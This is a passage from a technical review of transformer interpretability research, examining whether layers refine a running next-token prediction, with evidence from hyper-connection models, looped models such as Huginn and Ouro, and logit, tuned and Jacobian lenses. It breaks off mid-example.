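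The streams also carried different content. They start as identical copies, but from the second layer onwards their average cosine similarity was about 0.4. Mixing happened mostly early. In the first half of the network, a stream took about 9% of its carried-over content from other streams at each sublayer, on average, compared with about 2% in the second half. (These percentages are twice the deviation from the identity matrix that Zhao and colleagues report.)

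Interventions without retraining showed which parts mattered:

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Early mixing fixed at its average for each sublayer | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest weights kept | 2.4% (reading), 2.7% (writing) |
| Only the two largest weights kept | 12.1% (reading), 14.0% (writing) |

Keeping only two write weights also lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths questions from 96% to 58%, so a weight that looks minor on average can matter a lot for some tasks. The result for fixed mixing is encouraging for lenses because a fitted linear map can account for mixing that is the same for every token, though not for mixing that varies between tokens.

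These measurements rule out the simplest picture, in which every layer reads and revises one shared draft, but they don't show whether the prediction improves from layer to layer. A stream that few layers write to could store an intermediate result for later use, which would help compositional computation, but Zhao and colleagues didn't decode what the streams contain.

Smaller models can behave differently. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained small models with a form of mHC that needs less computation and found that the layers mostly read from and wrote to a single stream. From about layer 4, that stream also held most of the interpretable features they recovered. Replacing most of the mixing matrices with the identity during training left perplexity on the main validation set almost unchanged (26.22 against 25.93 for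 the medium model, 24.51 against 24.54 for the large one).

They trace the collapse to the streams starting as identical copies. A small early advantage can then grow as layers read from and write to the favoured stream more. Multiplying each copy by its own learned factors, all close to 1 at the start, made the stream sizes more even and lowered perplexity to 25.65 and 24.29. In a collapsed model, a lens on the dominant stream would show roughly what it shows in an ordinary network. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no single stream dominates.

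Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, looked for redundancy in a 781-million-parameter mHC model. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the resulting KL divergence disappeared. Restoring stream 0 removed 81% of the damage from losing streams 0 and 2, and restoring stream 2 removed 75%. Averaging would give similar numbers. If two streams push the output equally far in the same direction, losing both causes twice the error of losing one. For small errors, KL divergence grows as the square of the error, so restoring either stream would remove three-quarters of the damage. Zeroing whole streams is not a small change, though, so the match is only suggestive. Streams 1 and 3 were less interchangeable, with recoveries of 67% and 82%.

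Designers haven't settled on how much freedom to give the streams. Zhao and colleagues note that one recent model, Hy4-preview, carries four streams forward without mixing them, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses data-dependent gates.

### A separate stream for the answer

An ordinary residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, separates them with an architecture called Ledger Residuals. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream D, but can only add to an answer stream C:

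C_l = C_(l−1) + c_l P(D_l)

P is a learned map initialized to the identity, and the gate c_l, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the scratch stream layer l copies. The gates start nearly closed in early layers and more open in later ones. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only C.

The toy network Q kept its answer in a coordinate that the readout ignored and moved it at the end. Ledger Residuals build that arrangement into the design. They also make the answer stream a form of averaging, because unrolling the equation gives

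C_L = Σ c_l P(D_l)

The final answer is a weighted sum of many versions of the scratch state, so content that stays in the scratch state for several layers is added to the answer several times.

C is the obvious state for a logit lens to read here, but it will be nearly empty in early layers if their gates stay closed. Failing to read an answer there would then show only that the network hasn't copied it into C yet. A steady rise in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because the network could produce it by repeatedly copying a finished answer.

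Vemula used the design to study massive activations, a few coordinates that are thousands of times larger than the typical one, often at the first token of a text. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, C still developed this kind of outlier, smaller than in a standard transformer but more concentrated on the first token. A separate answer stream should have removed the outliers if they arise because one stream has two jobs. Penalising the model for copying too often made the outlier more persistent. Perplexity was about the same in every design. The outliers show that even a stream reserved for the answer holds content that serves another purpose, so researchers using a lens can't assume that everything in it is part of a prediction. The experiments didn't measure intermediate predictions, so they don't show whether separating the streams makes refinement stronger.

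### Reading chosen layers instead of the sum

In an ordinary network, layer 30 can't read the output of layer 3 on its own, because the stream has already added it to everything else. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives this example to motivate a different kind of connection, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, proposed to stop the growth of the pre-norm stream. Each layer receives a weighted average of earlier outputs:

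a_l = Σ α_(l,i) v_i, with α_(l,i) proportional to exp(q_l · Norm(v_i))

Here v_0 is the token's embedding, v_i is the output of layer i, and q_l is a vector that layer l learns. The weights α sum to 1, and they depend on the token because the layer outputs do.

If q_l is zero, all the weights are equal and a_l is the ordinary running sum divided by the number of terms. The division has no effect because the layer normalises its input. The new design therefore includes the pre-norm network as a special case, so refinement is still possible. But the design doesn't require refinement. One layer can take its input mainly from layer 3 and the next mainly from layer 20, and those inputs are then not two versions of the same estimate.

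Chen and colleagues trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way on 1.4 trillion tokens. Output sizes and gradients were more even across its layers than in the standard version, and it did better on every task they evaluated. These results support the claim that fixed addition dilutes late layers, but they don't show whether the late layers, with their greater influence, corrected a prediction or computed something new.

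A logit lens on a_l would show what layer l reads, but the curve could jump just because the next layer reads something else. A better substitute might apply the final readout's weighting to the outputs available so far. The less resource-intensive block version keeps more of the standard residual structure. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes this version, which adds outputs as usual within each block of layers and lets later layers select among the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model in which each block contains eight attention and feed-forward sublayers, or four transformer layers. Such a model has a running sum to read within each block, but the sum restarts at the next block.

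### Losses on intermediate layers

Deep supervision trains a network on the sum of the losses after each layer, which directly rewards reaching an answer early. The toy networks P and Q have the same final loss, but the sum over their three layers is 0.15 for P and 1.39 for Q, so deep supervision favours P. A third network that moves straight to (3, 0) in its first layer and then stays there has a sum of only 0.007, so deep supervision rewards an early answer more than a gradual one.

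Wang and colleagues' progressive training applies the same classifier and the same loss after every layer. The results for their 24-layer vision transformer on ImageNet fit the toy calculation:

| Layers applied | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.42 | 2.88 |
| 6 | 70.52 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 79.08 | 1.01 |
| 14 | 80.18 | 1.02 |
| 18 | 80.67 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 79.76 | 1.21 |

With ordinary training, the same design reached 0.12% accuracy after twelve layers and 76.70% at the end. Progressive training therefore created strong loss refinement in the first half of the network. In the second half, the loss rose by a fifth and accuracy hardly changed.

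The method also worked on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. With this fine-tuning on six text classification tasks, accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, whereas it fluctuated after ordinary fine-tuning. For text generation, Wang and colleagues applied the extra losses only to the last few layers, so that result is weaker evidence about the whole network.

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) wanted to speed up language models by letting them stop at an earlier layer. They first found that when Llama 1 7B completed a programming task, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average before its prediction was final, so even perfect early stopping would save only about a quarter of the computation. Some predictions also changed and later changed back. One token decoded as "range" as early as layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

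Elhoushi and colleagues add a loss at intermediate layers, computed with the model's own final readout. Later layers get larger weights because predicting is easier there. At the highest setting, with all 32 exits active, the final layer would receive about 9% of the total loss weight. This helps explain why supervising every layer at every step reduced the final layer's accuracy. To limit this effect, they activate only some exits at a time.

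The recipe also skips layers at random during training, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last. Training then lowers a weighted average of the loss with a layer and the loss without it, which discourages later layers from depending on one another. We expect this to favour averaging, or small optional corrections, over long chains of steps. This layer dropout differs from the dropout that Patrawala and colleagues discuss, which removes individual values. Layer dropout alone seldom trains an early exit, because it rarely skips all the final layers together. In a 32-layer model with a maximum rate of 0.2, it would skip all of the last four layers in only about one case in 800.

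The two parts together made early predictions more accurate. Elhoushi and colleagues then let early layers draft several tokens and used the remaining layers to check and correct them, which made generation up to 2.16 times faster. Such a model is trained to predict from its intermediate layers, so its logit lens readings are meaningful, but they are poor evidence about models trained to predict only from the last layer. Oskin's earlier experiments give another reason for caution, because their penalties made intermediate predictions agree with the final one while large contributions cancelled out.

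Early exit without special training may be getting harder. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found less similarity between layers in newer models, but many things changed between model generations, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause. gpt-oss-20B was an exception, with logits that stayed close to the final ones across its layers. Yet Hu found that 85% of this model's top guesses settled only in the last quarter of the network. These findings are compatible because the top-ranked tokens can change order while the logits as a whole stay nearly the same.

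### Units trained to be legible

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) tried to make the individual parts of a 12-layer, 125-million-parameter model readable. Each MLP unit combines two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. Some units compute A·B ("A and B") and others compute A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"). Attention carries values of the same form.

A penalty pushes each detector's value v towards 0 or 1. Averaged over many inputs, the penalty is

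E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var

where μ is the mean of v and var its variance. A detector that is always off satisfies it as well as a useful one, and at first most detectors stopped responding to their input. Oskin fixed this by also penalising detectors whose variance was too low. In the best version, 78% of the MLP detectors were both decisive and responsive, and quality was close to that of a conventional model.

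The logit lens still failed in the middle of this network, with a decoding accuracy of only 5–8%, while a learned linear lens reached 30–36%. The training constrains what a unit detects but not what it writes, so readable units need not produce a readable running answer. Forcing units to write in readable directions is also risky. In earlier work, Oskin found that tying an attention head's output to the vocabulary made the head collapse into a fixed preference for common tokens.

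Oskin also traced how the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Relevant words appeared from layer 9 with the logit lens and from layer 3 with the tuned lens. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Oskin read the logit lens only at the last position but the tuned lens at whichever position looked most relevant. Legible units make it easier to see what each layer responds to, but this single training run provides no evidence that they strengthen prediction refinement.

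### Language models and other kinds of model

Vision transformers and next-token models share most of their architecture, but their loss falls differently across layers. After sixteen layers, the ordinary 24-layer vision transformer's loss was still close to that of guessing all classes with equal probability, whereas GPT-2 XL's median loss on idioms fell through almost the whole network. The data may explain part of this difference. A language model's readout can lower the loss early by favouring common tokens, but ImageNet's classes are almost equally frequent, so favouring common classes would help little. Testing this explanation would require an image set with very unequal classes, or a language loss measured relative to token frequency.

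The residual stream also grows in vision models. Sun and colleagues trained a small vision transformer without its usual scaling of updates, and the variance in its deeper layers exceeded 3,000. Shrinking the updates with depth kept the variance below 150 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8%. Scaling the normalised inputs instead, as in the language models, lowered accuracy to 66.4%.

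Sun and colleagues tested BERT-Large, a masked-token model, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Removing its late layers hurt performance far more than removing its early ones, the reverse of what they found in next-token models. But BERT-Large is also a post-norm model, and the same reversal appeared between their 130M models that differed only in normalisation. The BERT-Large result is therefore not evidence that predicting masked tokens changes refinement.

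None of these comparisons includes a diffusion model, which runs its whole network many times to turn noise into an image or text. Its output can improve from one run to the next even if no layer refines anything within a run. A fair comparison with a next-token model would have to measure the change from layer to layer within a single denoising step.

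## What happens when a network is built to iterate?

A looped model runs one block of layers several times, using the same weights each time. If repeating an operation is enough to produce refinement, looped models should show it most clearly.

### Two ways to build a loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two layers, the prelude, turn the text into an embedded input e. The next four, the core, run repeatedly, and the last two, the coda, turn the final state into a prediction. The state starts as random noise, s_0, and every loop computes

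s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

where R is the core. With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of about 32, and gradients passed back through only the last eight.

The core receives the input e in every loop because a loop that gets its input only at the start can lose it. For example, repeating the rule x → 0.5x + e converges to 2e, which is different for each input. If e only sets the starting value and the rule is x → 0.5x, every input converges to 0. Geiping and colleagues compare the core to gradient descent, which also needs the data at every step.

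Building a loop into the model didn't guarantee that looping would help. In an early training run, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, and perplexity was the same after one loop as after 32. The researchers fixed this by lowering the learning rate and normalising the stream after each addition as well as before each sublayer.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, present Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers four times and doesn't feed the input back in. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. The model makes a prediction at the end of every loop, and a small gate gives each loop t a probability p_t of being the place to stop. For each token, training minimises

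Σ p_t Loss_t − β H(p)

where Loss_t is the next-token loss after loop t, β sets the strength of the second term, and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal. Without the entropy term, the weight would gather on the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they would get more weight, then more training, and would improve further.

Ouro has deep supervision at the end of each loop, and Huginn's random stopping points have a similar effect. If the answer improves from one loop to the next in these models, the training objective is partly responsible. Neither objective directly constrains the layers inside a loop.

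### How many loops help?

The table gives Huginn's accuracy in percent on two sets of science questions, and on GSM8K maths problems that it had to answer without writing out its working. The GSM8K results come from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Loops | ARC-Easy | SciQ | GSM8K, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 47.1 | – |
| 4 | 57.2 | 84.8 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 4.5 |
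| 16 | 68.4 | 93.6 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 4.9 |
| 64 | – | – | 4.7 |
| 256 | – | – | 4.6 |

The one-loop scores exaggerate the value of looping. During training, the model almost never stopped after one loop, so the coda was hardly trained on such early states. A fairer comparison is with a matching model trained with only one pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, that model scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy and the looped model scored 53.6%, though the looped model used far more computation per token.

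The useful number of loops also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8–12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

Looping didn't replace writing out the working on GSM8K. In the tests by Geiping and colleagues, Huginn solved 34.8% of the problems with 32 loops when it could write out its working, but never reached 5% without doing so. With 32 loops, the computation is 132 layers deep, which should be enough for the few steps in a grade-school problem, so a shortage of layers probably isn't the main obstacle.

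Ouro scores best when it runs for close to the number of loops it trained with. OlympiadBench contains competition-level problems. The "Thinking" versions of Ouro had extra training on long written reasoning.

| Loops | 1.4B: ARC-Easy | 1.4B: MMLU | 1.4B Thinking: OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking: OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
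| 3 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 84.0 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 82.9 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 82.0 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 82.1 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Doubling the loops from four to eight lowers the base model's score by two or three points but nearly halves the score of the larger Thinking model. The Thinking models write long solutions before they answer, so a slight worsening of each token could add up to a large drop in score.

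Zhu and colleagues also compared the answers from different loops on 1,000 pairs of questions, where the model had to judge whether the two questions meant the same thing. Loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361 pairs, so the yes-or-no answer flipped on the other 639. The researchers see this as a sign that later loops analyze the pairs further instead of confirming an early guess. But a general shift from "yes" to "no" would produce the same flips without any closer analysis.

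### Converging on the wrong answer

A loop can converge without being right. The rule x → 0.5x + 1 halves the distance to 2 at every step:

| Loops | x | Error if the right answer is 3 | Error if the right answer is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the right answer is 3, every loop reduces the error, but the error converges to 1. If the right answer is 1.4, the second loop gives the best result and further loops make it worse. The path is the same in both cases and shows convergent refinement, but only the first case shows loss refinement at every loop.

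Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether real models converge. They ran four models for 128 loops on maths problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn settled quickly, as did Parcae, another looped model that receives its input in every loop, and a small Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one. Ouro's state kept drifting, yet its answers in the question-pair test hardly changed from one loop to the next after the fourth, so a stable answer is poor evidence of a stable state.

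Geiping and colleagues had noticed that the states of some Huginn tokens never settle, but circle in "orbits" or drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found that such tokens are rare, making up about 0.02% of the tokens in GSM8K questions with no system prompt and 0.14% with the long system prompt that the Huginn team had used for its orbit plots. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

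Feeding the input back in seems important for convergence. In randomly initialised networks, it let most designs converge, and no design converged without it. In one design without it, successive states pointed in nearly the same direction, but only because the residual stream kept growing.

Blayney and colleagues then trained small Parcae-style models in which a fixed factor ρ multiplies the state carried into the next loop, much like the 0.5 in the toy rule. Training used at most 16 loops. When the models ran for longer, perplexity stayed level with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and perplexity rose. Since little else differed, this is good evidence that stability makes extra loops harmless, though not useful, since perplexity didn't improve.

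Even in a model that converges, tokens in the same text can converge after different numbers of loops, which an average convergence curve would hide. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% in every later loop. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and the rank correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it took to converge was only 0.14.

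Huang and colleagues also found that convergence depends on how many loops the gradients pass through in training. They trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when gradients had passed through all five loops, but by at most 2% when they had passed through only the last two. A likely reason is that full gradients can tune the early loops to produce a particular state at the fifth. Truncated gradients improve only the last two loops, starting from whatever state the earlier ones produce.

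In each loop of a looped model, attention normally reads the states that earlier tokens have in that same loop. If those tokens have converged, later tokens should be able to read their final states in every loop instead. This change raised perplexity by 21% in the model with full gradients and by at most 3% in the one with truncated gradients. Reports about Ouro conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that a similar change barely affected its GSM8K accuracy during generation (78.85% against 78.92%), while Huang and colleagues cite a study in which it collapsed.

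For a given training budget, training on a broad range of loop counts also makes a model more tolerant of such changes but less accurate at the depth users will run.

### A fixed point for every layer

A loop can settle as a whole while the layers inside it keep changing the state. Suppose that the rule x → 0.5x + 1 consists of two layers, one that adds 2 and one that halves the result. Starting from 0, the state goes

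0, 2, 1, 3, 1.5, 3.5, 1.75, …

The value approaches 4 after the adding layer and 2 after the halving layer. In the limit, the two layers' updates are +2 and −2 in every loop, so further looping does not shrink them.

Blayney and colleagues prove in general that if a block of layers reaches a fixed point, every layer in the block has its own fixed point. The three converging models follow cycles of this kind. To detect convergence, we therefore have to compare the same layer in successive loops. If we looked at the length of individual updates instead, we would wrongly conclude that the toy loop never converges.

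The cycle provides another explanation for opposing updates, at least in looped models. Once a loop has settled, the changes to the state over one pass must sum to zero, so some of them have to undo others. The ordinary models that Patrawala and colleagues studied don't have this constraint.

Within each loop, the layers behave much like the full depth of an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens. In Ouro, this spread rose and fell within every loop, much as it does once across an ordinary Llama model. Classifiers trained to pick the right answer from the state did best in the middle of the loop, while the logit lens did better towards the end. In the converted Llama model, the prelude and coda kept the roles of the original's first and last layers, and the loop repeated the middle stages.

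In Ouro's later loops, logit lens accuracy fell over the early layers before it rose again. Ouro has no separate coda, so each loop must end in a readable prediction, which the start of the next loop changes back into a less readable form. The prediction can improve from loop to loop but still move away from the final answer within each one.

Huginn was an exception, with an attention pattern unlike that of any ordinary model in the comparison. The researchers attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the stream. Parcae did resemble an ordinary network, and the closest match was a control with the same architecture trained with a single pass. The stages therefore don't depend on looping, and finding them in an ordinary model isn't evidence that it iterates.

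### What the loops compute

Lu and colleagues looked for reasoning steps inside Huginn's loops. They gave the model short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, asked for only the answer, and ran 16 loops. They decoded the state after every layer with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through the coda before the unembedding.

The two lenses disagreed in a regular pattern. With the logit lens, the model's final answer ranked well after most core layers but very badly after the fourth. With the coda lens, it ranked well only after the fourth. From the same fourth-layer state, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. In normal use, the coda receives only the fourth layer's output, and each layer's output in a cycle can settle in a different place. Neither lens showed a smooth approach to the answer across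 all the layers.

To trace the steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model solved 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should rank highly before 7 does. Instead, both results rose quickly in the rankings during the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. The two then changed places around the sixth loop in most examples, which the researchers do not explain.

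They conclude that there is little evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning, though it may still exist in a form these tools don't detect. The test has some weaknesses. The core has four layers, so the model might compute both results in a single loop. They used the word "the" as the baseline, so a high rank for the intermediate result may show only that the model expected a digit. Huginn also answered just 19% of the full question set correctly, so it may have no reliable procedure for the tools to detect.

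Looped networks can learn steps that depend on earlier ones when a task requires them. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 in one go. On expressions with 24 operations, a 12-layer transformer with separate weights for each layer reached 34.8% accuracy. Three layers looped four times reached 92.2% with the same computation, and two layers looped six times reached 78.0%. Six layers looped twice did about as well as the ordinary model, at 35.1%.

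The 12-layer transformer could have represented the looped solution by learning four copies of the same three layers, but training didn't produce it. Sharing weights evidently made a repeated procedure easier to learn. In a separate test, looping didn't help models store more facts; they held about two bits per parameter either way.

A looped network can also converge while each loop computes something new from the previous result. For example, a table might start by recording which places in a road network are directly connected. Each loop joins every pair of known routes that meet, so the table covers routes of up to 2 roads after the first loop, then 4, then 8. It stops changing once it contains every possible route. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified looped transformer can answer questions about such connections in a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the longest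 distance. We therefore can't tell from convergence alone whether a looped model was correcting a draft or building on intermediate results.

### Solving for the fixed point

If only the end point of a loop matters, a network can try to compute it directly. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced this approach in 2019 with deep equilibrium models, which use a root-finding algorithm to look for a state that satisfies

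h* = F(h*, e)

Training doesn't have to store the path to h*, because the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the weights θ depends only on the fixed point itself:

dh*/dθ = (I − J)^(−1) ∂F/∂θ

Here J is the derivative of F with respect to the state. In the toy rule, J is 0.5 and the first factor is 2, so raising the constant from 1 to 1.1 moves the fixed point from 2 to 2.2.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, combine this idea with an ordinary transformer in their Attractor Models. The transformer, which they call the backbone, proposes an output vector y_0. A usually smaller module T then refines it:

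y_(t+1) = T(y_t + y_0)

The solver stops when the vector barely changes. Every y_t can go straight to the unembedding, so the model is designed to have a readable draft at each step. As in Huginn, the module needs its input at every step. When y_0 served only as the starting point, 12.4% of tokens converged within the allowed number of steps, compared with 99.7% in the full design.

An Attractor Model with 770 million parameters reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. But the trained model gains little from iterating. Its quality peaked after one refinement step, and decoding the backbone's proposal without refinement was nearly as good. Even without its solver, the 140-million-parameter version matched or beat a Parcae model of the same size running eight loops.

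Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. During training, the backbone learns to place its proposal close to the fixed point that the solver would find. The backbone is an untied network, so its layers now do work that the loop was designed to do. The experiments don't show whether they do it gradually or in a few large steps.

The researchers also argue that the factor (I − J)^(−1) steers training away from unstable loops. But they trained their language models with an approximation that replaces this factor with the identity matrix, so the factor can't explain why those models were stable.

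Huang and colleagues likewise trained a network to predict a looped model's final state directly, and used it in place of the loops while the model read its prompt. Average scores on standard tasks fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points, so most of what the loops contribute at that stage can be predicted without computing the intermediate steps.

### Ordinary layers made to repeat

If the middle layers of an ordinary transformer already refine a shared draft, running them again might improve it further. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested this without retraining. They chose a range of layers in Gemma 2 2B, ran it three times and measured accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They tried every possible range, and every one lowered accuracy, in some cases almost to chance.

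Their remedy was to average the state after each repetition with the earlier ones. After the first repetition, for example, the state becomes

(h + F(h)) / 2

where h is the state after the normal pass through the chosen layers and F is one more pass through them. This halves the extra step. Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down their repeated image block for a similar reason.

With averaging, the best range of layers in Gemma 2 2B was in the middle of the network, and accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 68.75% to 69.53%. That gain is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the layers. On GSM8K, which they didn't use to choose the layers, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.0%. Nearly all the gains are within the reported error, which is about one point or less on most benchmarks. A question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences, but the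 paper doesn't report one. Llama 3 8B improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

Replacing the extra step with random noise of the same size generally did worse than averaging, so the direction of the repeated update has some value. Even so, these results do little to support the idea that ordinary layers are interchangeable refinement steps. If a layer moves the state towards a fixed point, running it again should do little harm. Plain repetition of Gemma's layers generally did cause harm, at least at full strength. Averaging also keeps the state close to the original, which limits both the possible harm and benefit.

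Further training can change this. The converted Llama model began with untied layers, and its loop converged after training with repetition. The layers of an ordinary network can therefore learn to iterate, although single-pass next-token training does not specifically encourage iteration.

Depth growing lies between the two designs, because the layers added during training are often copies of existing ones. Zhu and colleagues made the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers after three trillion tokens of training. If the copied stack follows the original, one pass through the new network is at first identical to two loops of the old one. The copies can then diverge as training continues. Zhu and colleagues report that the change went smoothly and credit the shared weights, which makes sense because Ouro's layers had already learned to work on the output of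 their own stack.

An ordinary transformer isn't trained to apply its layers repeatedly. Copying them is the same plain repetition that hurt Gemma's performance, and later training has to repair the damage. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that depth-grown models can still make good use of their depth, but their layers may be similar partly because they were copied from the same ones. Similar layers in a grown model are therefore weaker evidence that the task favours repeated refinement than similar layers in a network whose weights were all initialised independently.

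## What must be true for a vocabulary lens to work?

In the looped model Huginn, one lens decoded a state to unrelated words, and another decoded the same state to digits. A vocabulary lens produces a ranked list of tokens for any vector. Whether that list describes the network depends on four assumptions, and a network can satisfy some of them without the others.

### Four assumptions

The logit lens assumes shared coordinates, meaning that a direction represents the same thing in an intermediate state as in the final state. Fixed translation is a weaker assumption that lets directions change with depth, as long as each layer has a single linear map that converts them into output directions for every input. All three lenses also assume single-token names, because they can report content only as scores for individual vocabulary entries. The draft assumption is that the content they report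 is the network's current guess at the next token.

| Assumption | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinates | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fixed translation | Needed, with a map that changes nothing | Needed, with a map fitted to the final output | Needed, with a map computed from derivatives |
| Single-token names | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Draft of the next token | Needed only if we call the reading a prediction | Part of the training target | Not needed |

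Whether a vocabulary lens works doesn't settle whether a network refines its predictions. Of the four assumptions, only the draft assumption concerns prediction refinement, which also requires the draft to move steadily towards the final answer. The other three concern legibility. A network asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has might write "spider" in output directions at one layer and "eight" at a later one. The logit lens would read both correctly, although "spider" was never a prediction of the next word. Conversely, a model that rotates its state at every layer could improve its prediction step by step while the logit lens returned nonsense.

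### What addition does not guarantee

Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the additive rule doesn't automatically supply shared coordinates, even though every layer writes into the same vector. The state is linear in the layers' updates, because it is their sum with a weight of 1 on each, but this doesn't determine how a later state depends on an earlier one. If we add a vector v to the state after layer q, every later layer reads a changed input. Its attention, MLP and normalisation respond nonlinearly, so the later updates change too. The final state therefore shifts by v plus the changes in those updates, and this total is not a simple function of v.

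A network without skip connections fits the same formula, because its state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest output and 0 on the rest. If that counts as linearity, every stack of layers is linear, so this property can't be what makes the logit lens valid for transformers. The architecture guarantees a linear relation only between the last normalised state and the logits.

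This argument removes a justification for the lens but doesn't show that the lens fails. Skip connections give a small change a direct route to the final state, which a plain network lacks. Hewitt allows that training may favour functions that use this additive route, which would explain why additive interventions often work approximately. How well they work would then depend on the trained weights, which fits the logit lens's success on GPT-2 and its failure on BLOOM.

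A lens has to use one map to translate every input, and the assumption that this works needs evidence too. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that for a single input, a linear system can reproduce a language model's prediction almost exactly. The method worked on models up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But the linear system depends on the input, so this result doesn't show that one map works for all inputs.

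### The averaged derivative

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They wanted to find content that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. For each layer l they computed

J_l = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t) ]

This is the derivative of the final state at position t′ with respect to the state of layer l at position t. The average E runs over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like the model's pretraining data. The result is one matrix per layer, and the reading is

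JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_l is a lens vector for one token. If we ignore normalisation, this vector is the direction in which a small change to the state would, on average, most increase that token's logit at the current position or a later one. Computing the matrices requires only backward passes through the model, with no training. A lens computed from as few as ten sequences recovered hidden intermediate results better than the other two lenses.

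A lens that includes later positions doesn't need the draft assumption. Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear a little later, so the derivative at later positions can detect it. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in the quantitative tests, and attributes most of the lens's advantage to later positions.

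The derivative for a single prompt would mix a direction's general meaning with its effects specific to that prompt. Averaging across contexts keeps what they have in common. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method. The toy network Q shows what averaging can do and what it can lose.

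Before its last layer, Q's state is (0, 3), with the answer in the second coordinate, which the readout ignores. The last layer adds (h2, −h2). The derivative of the final state is therefore

J = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

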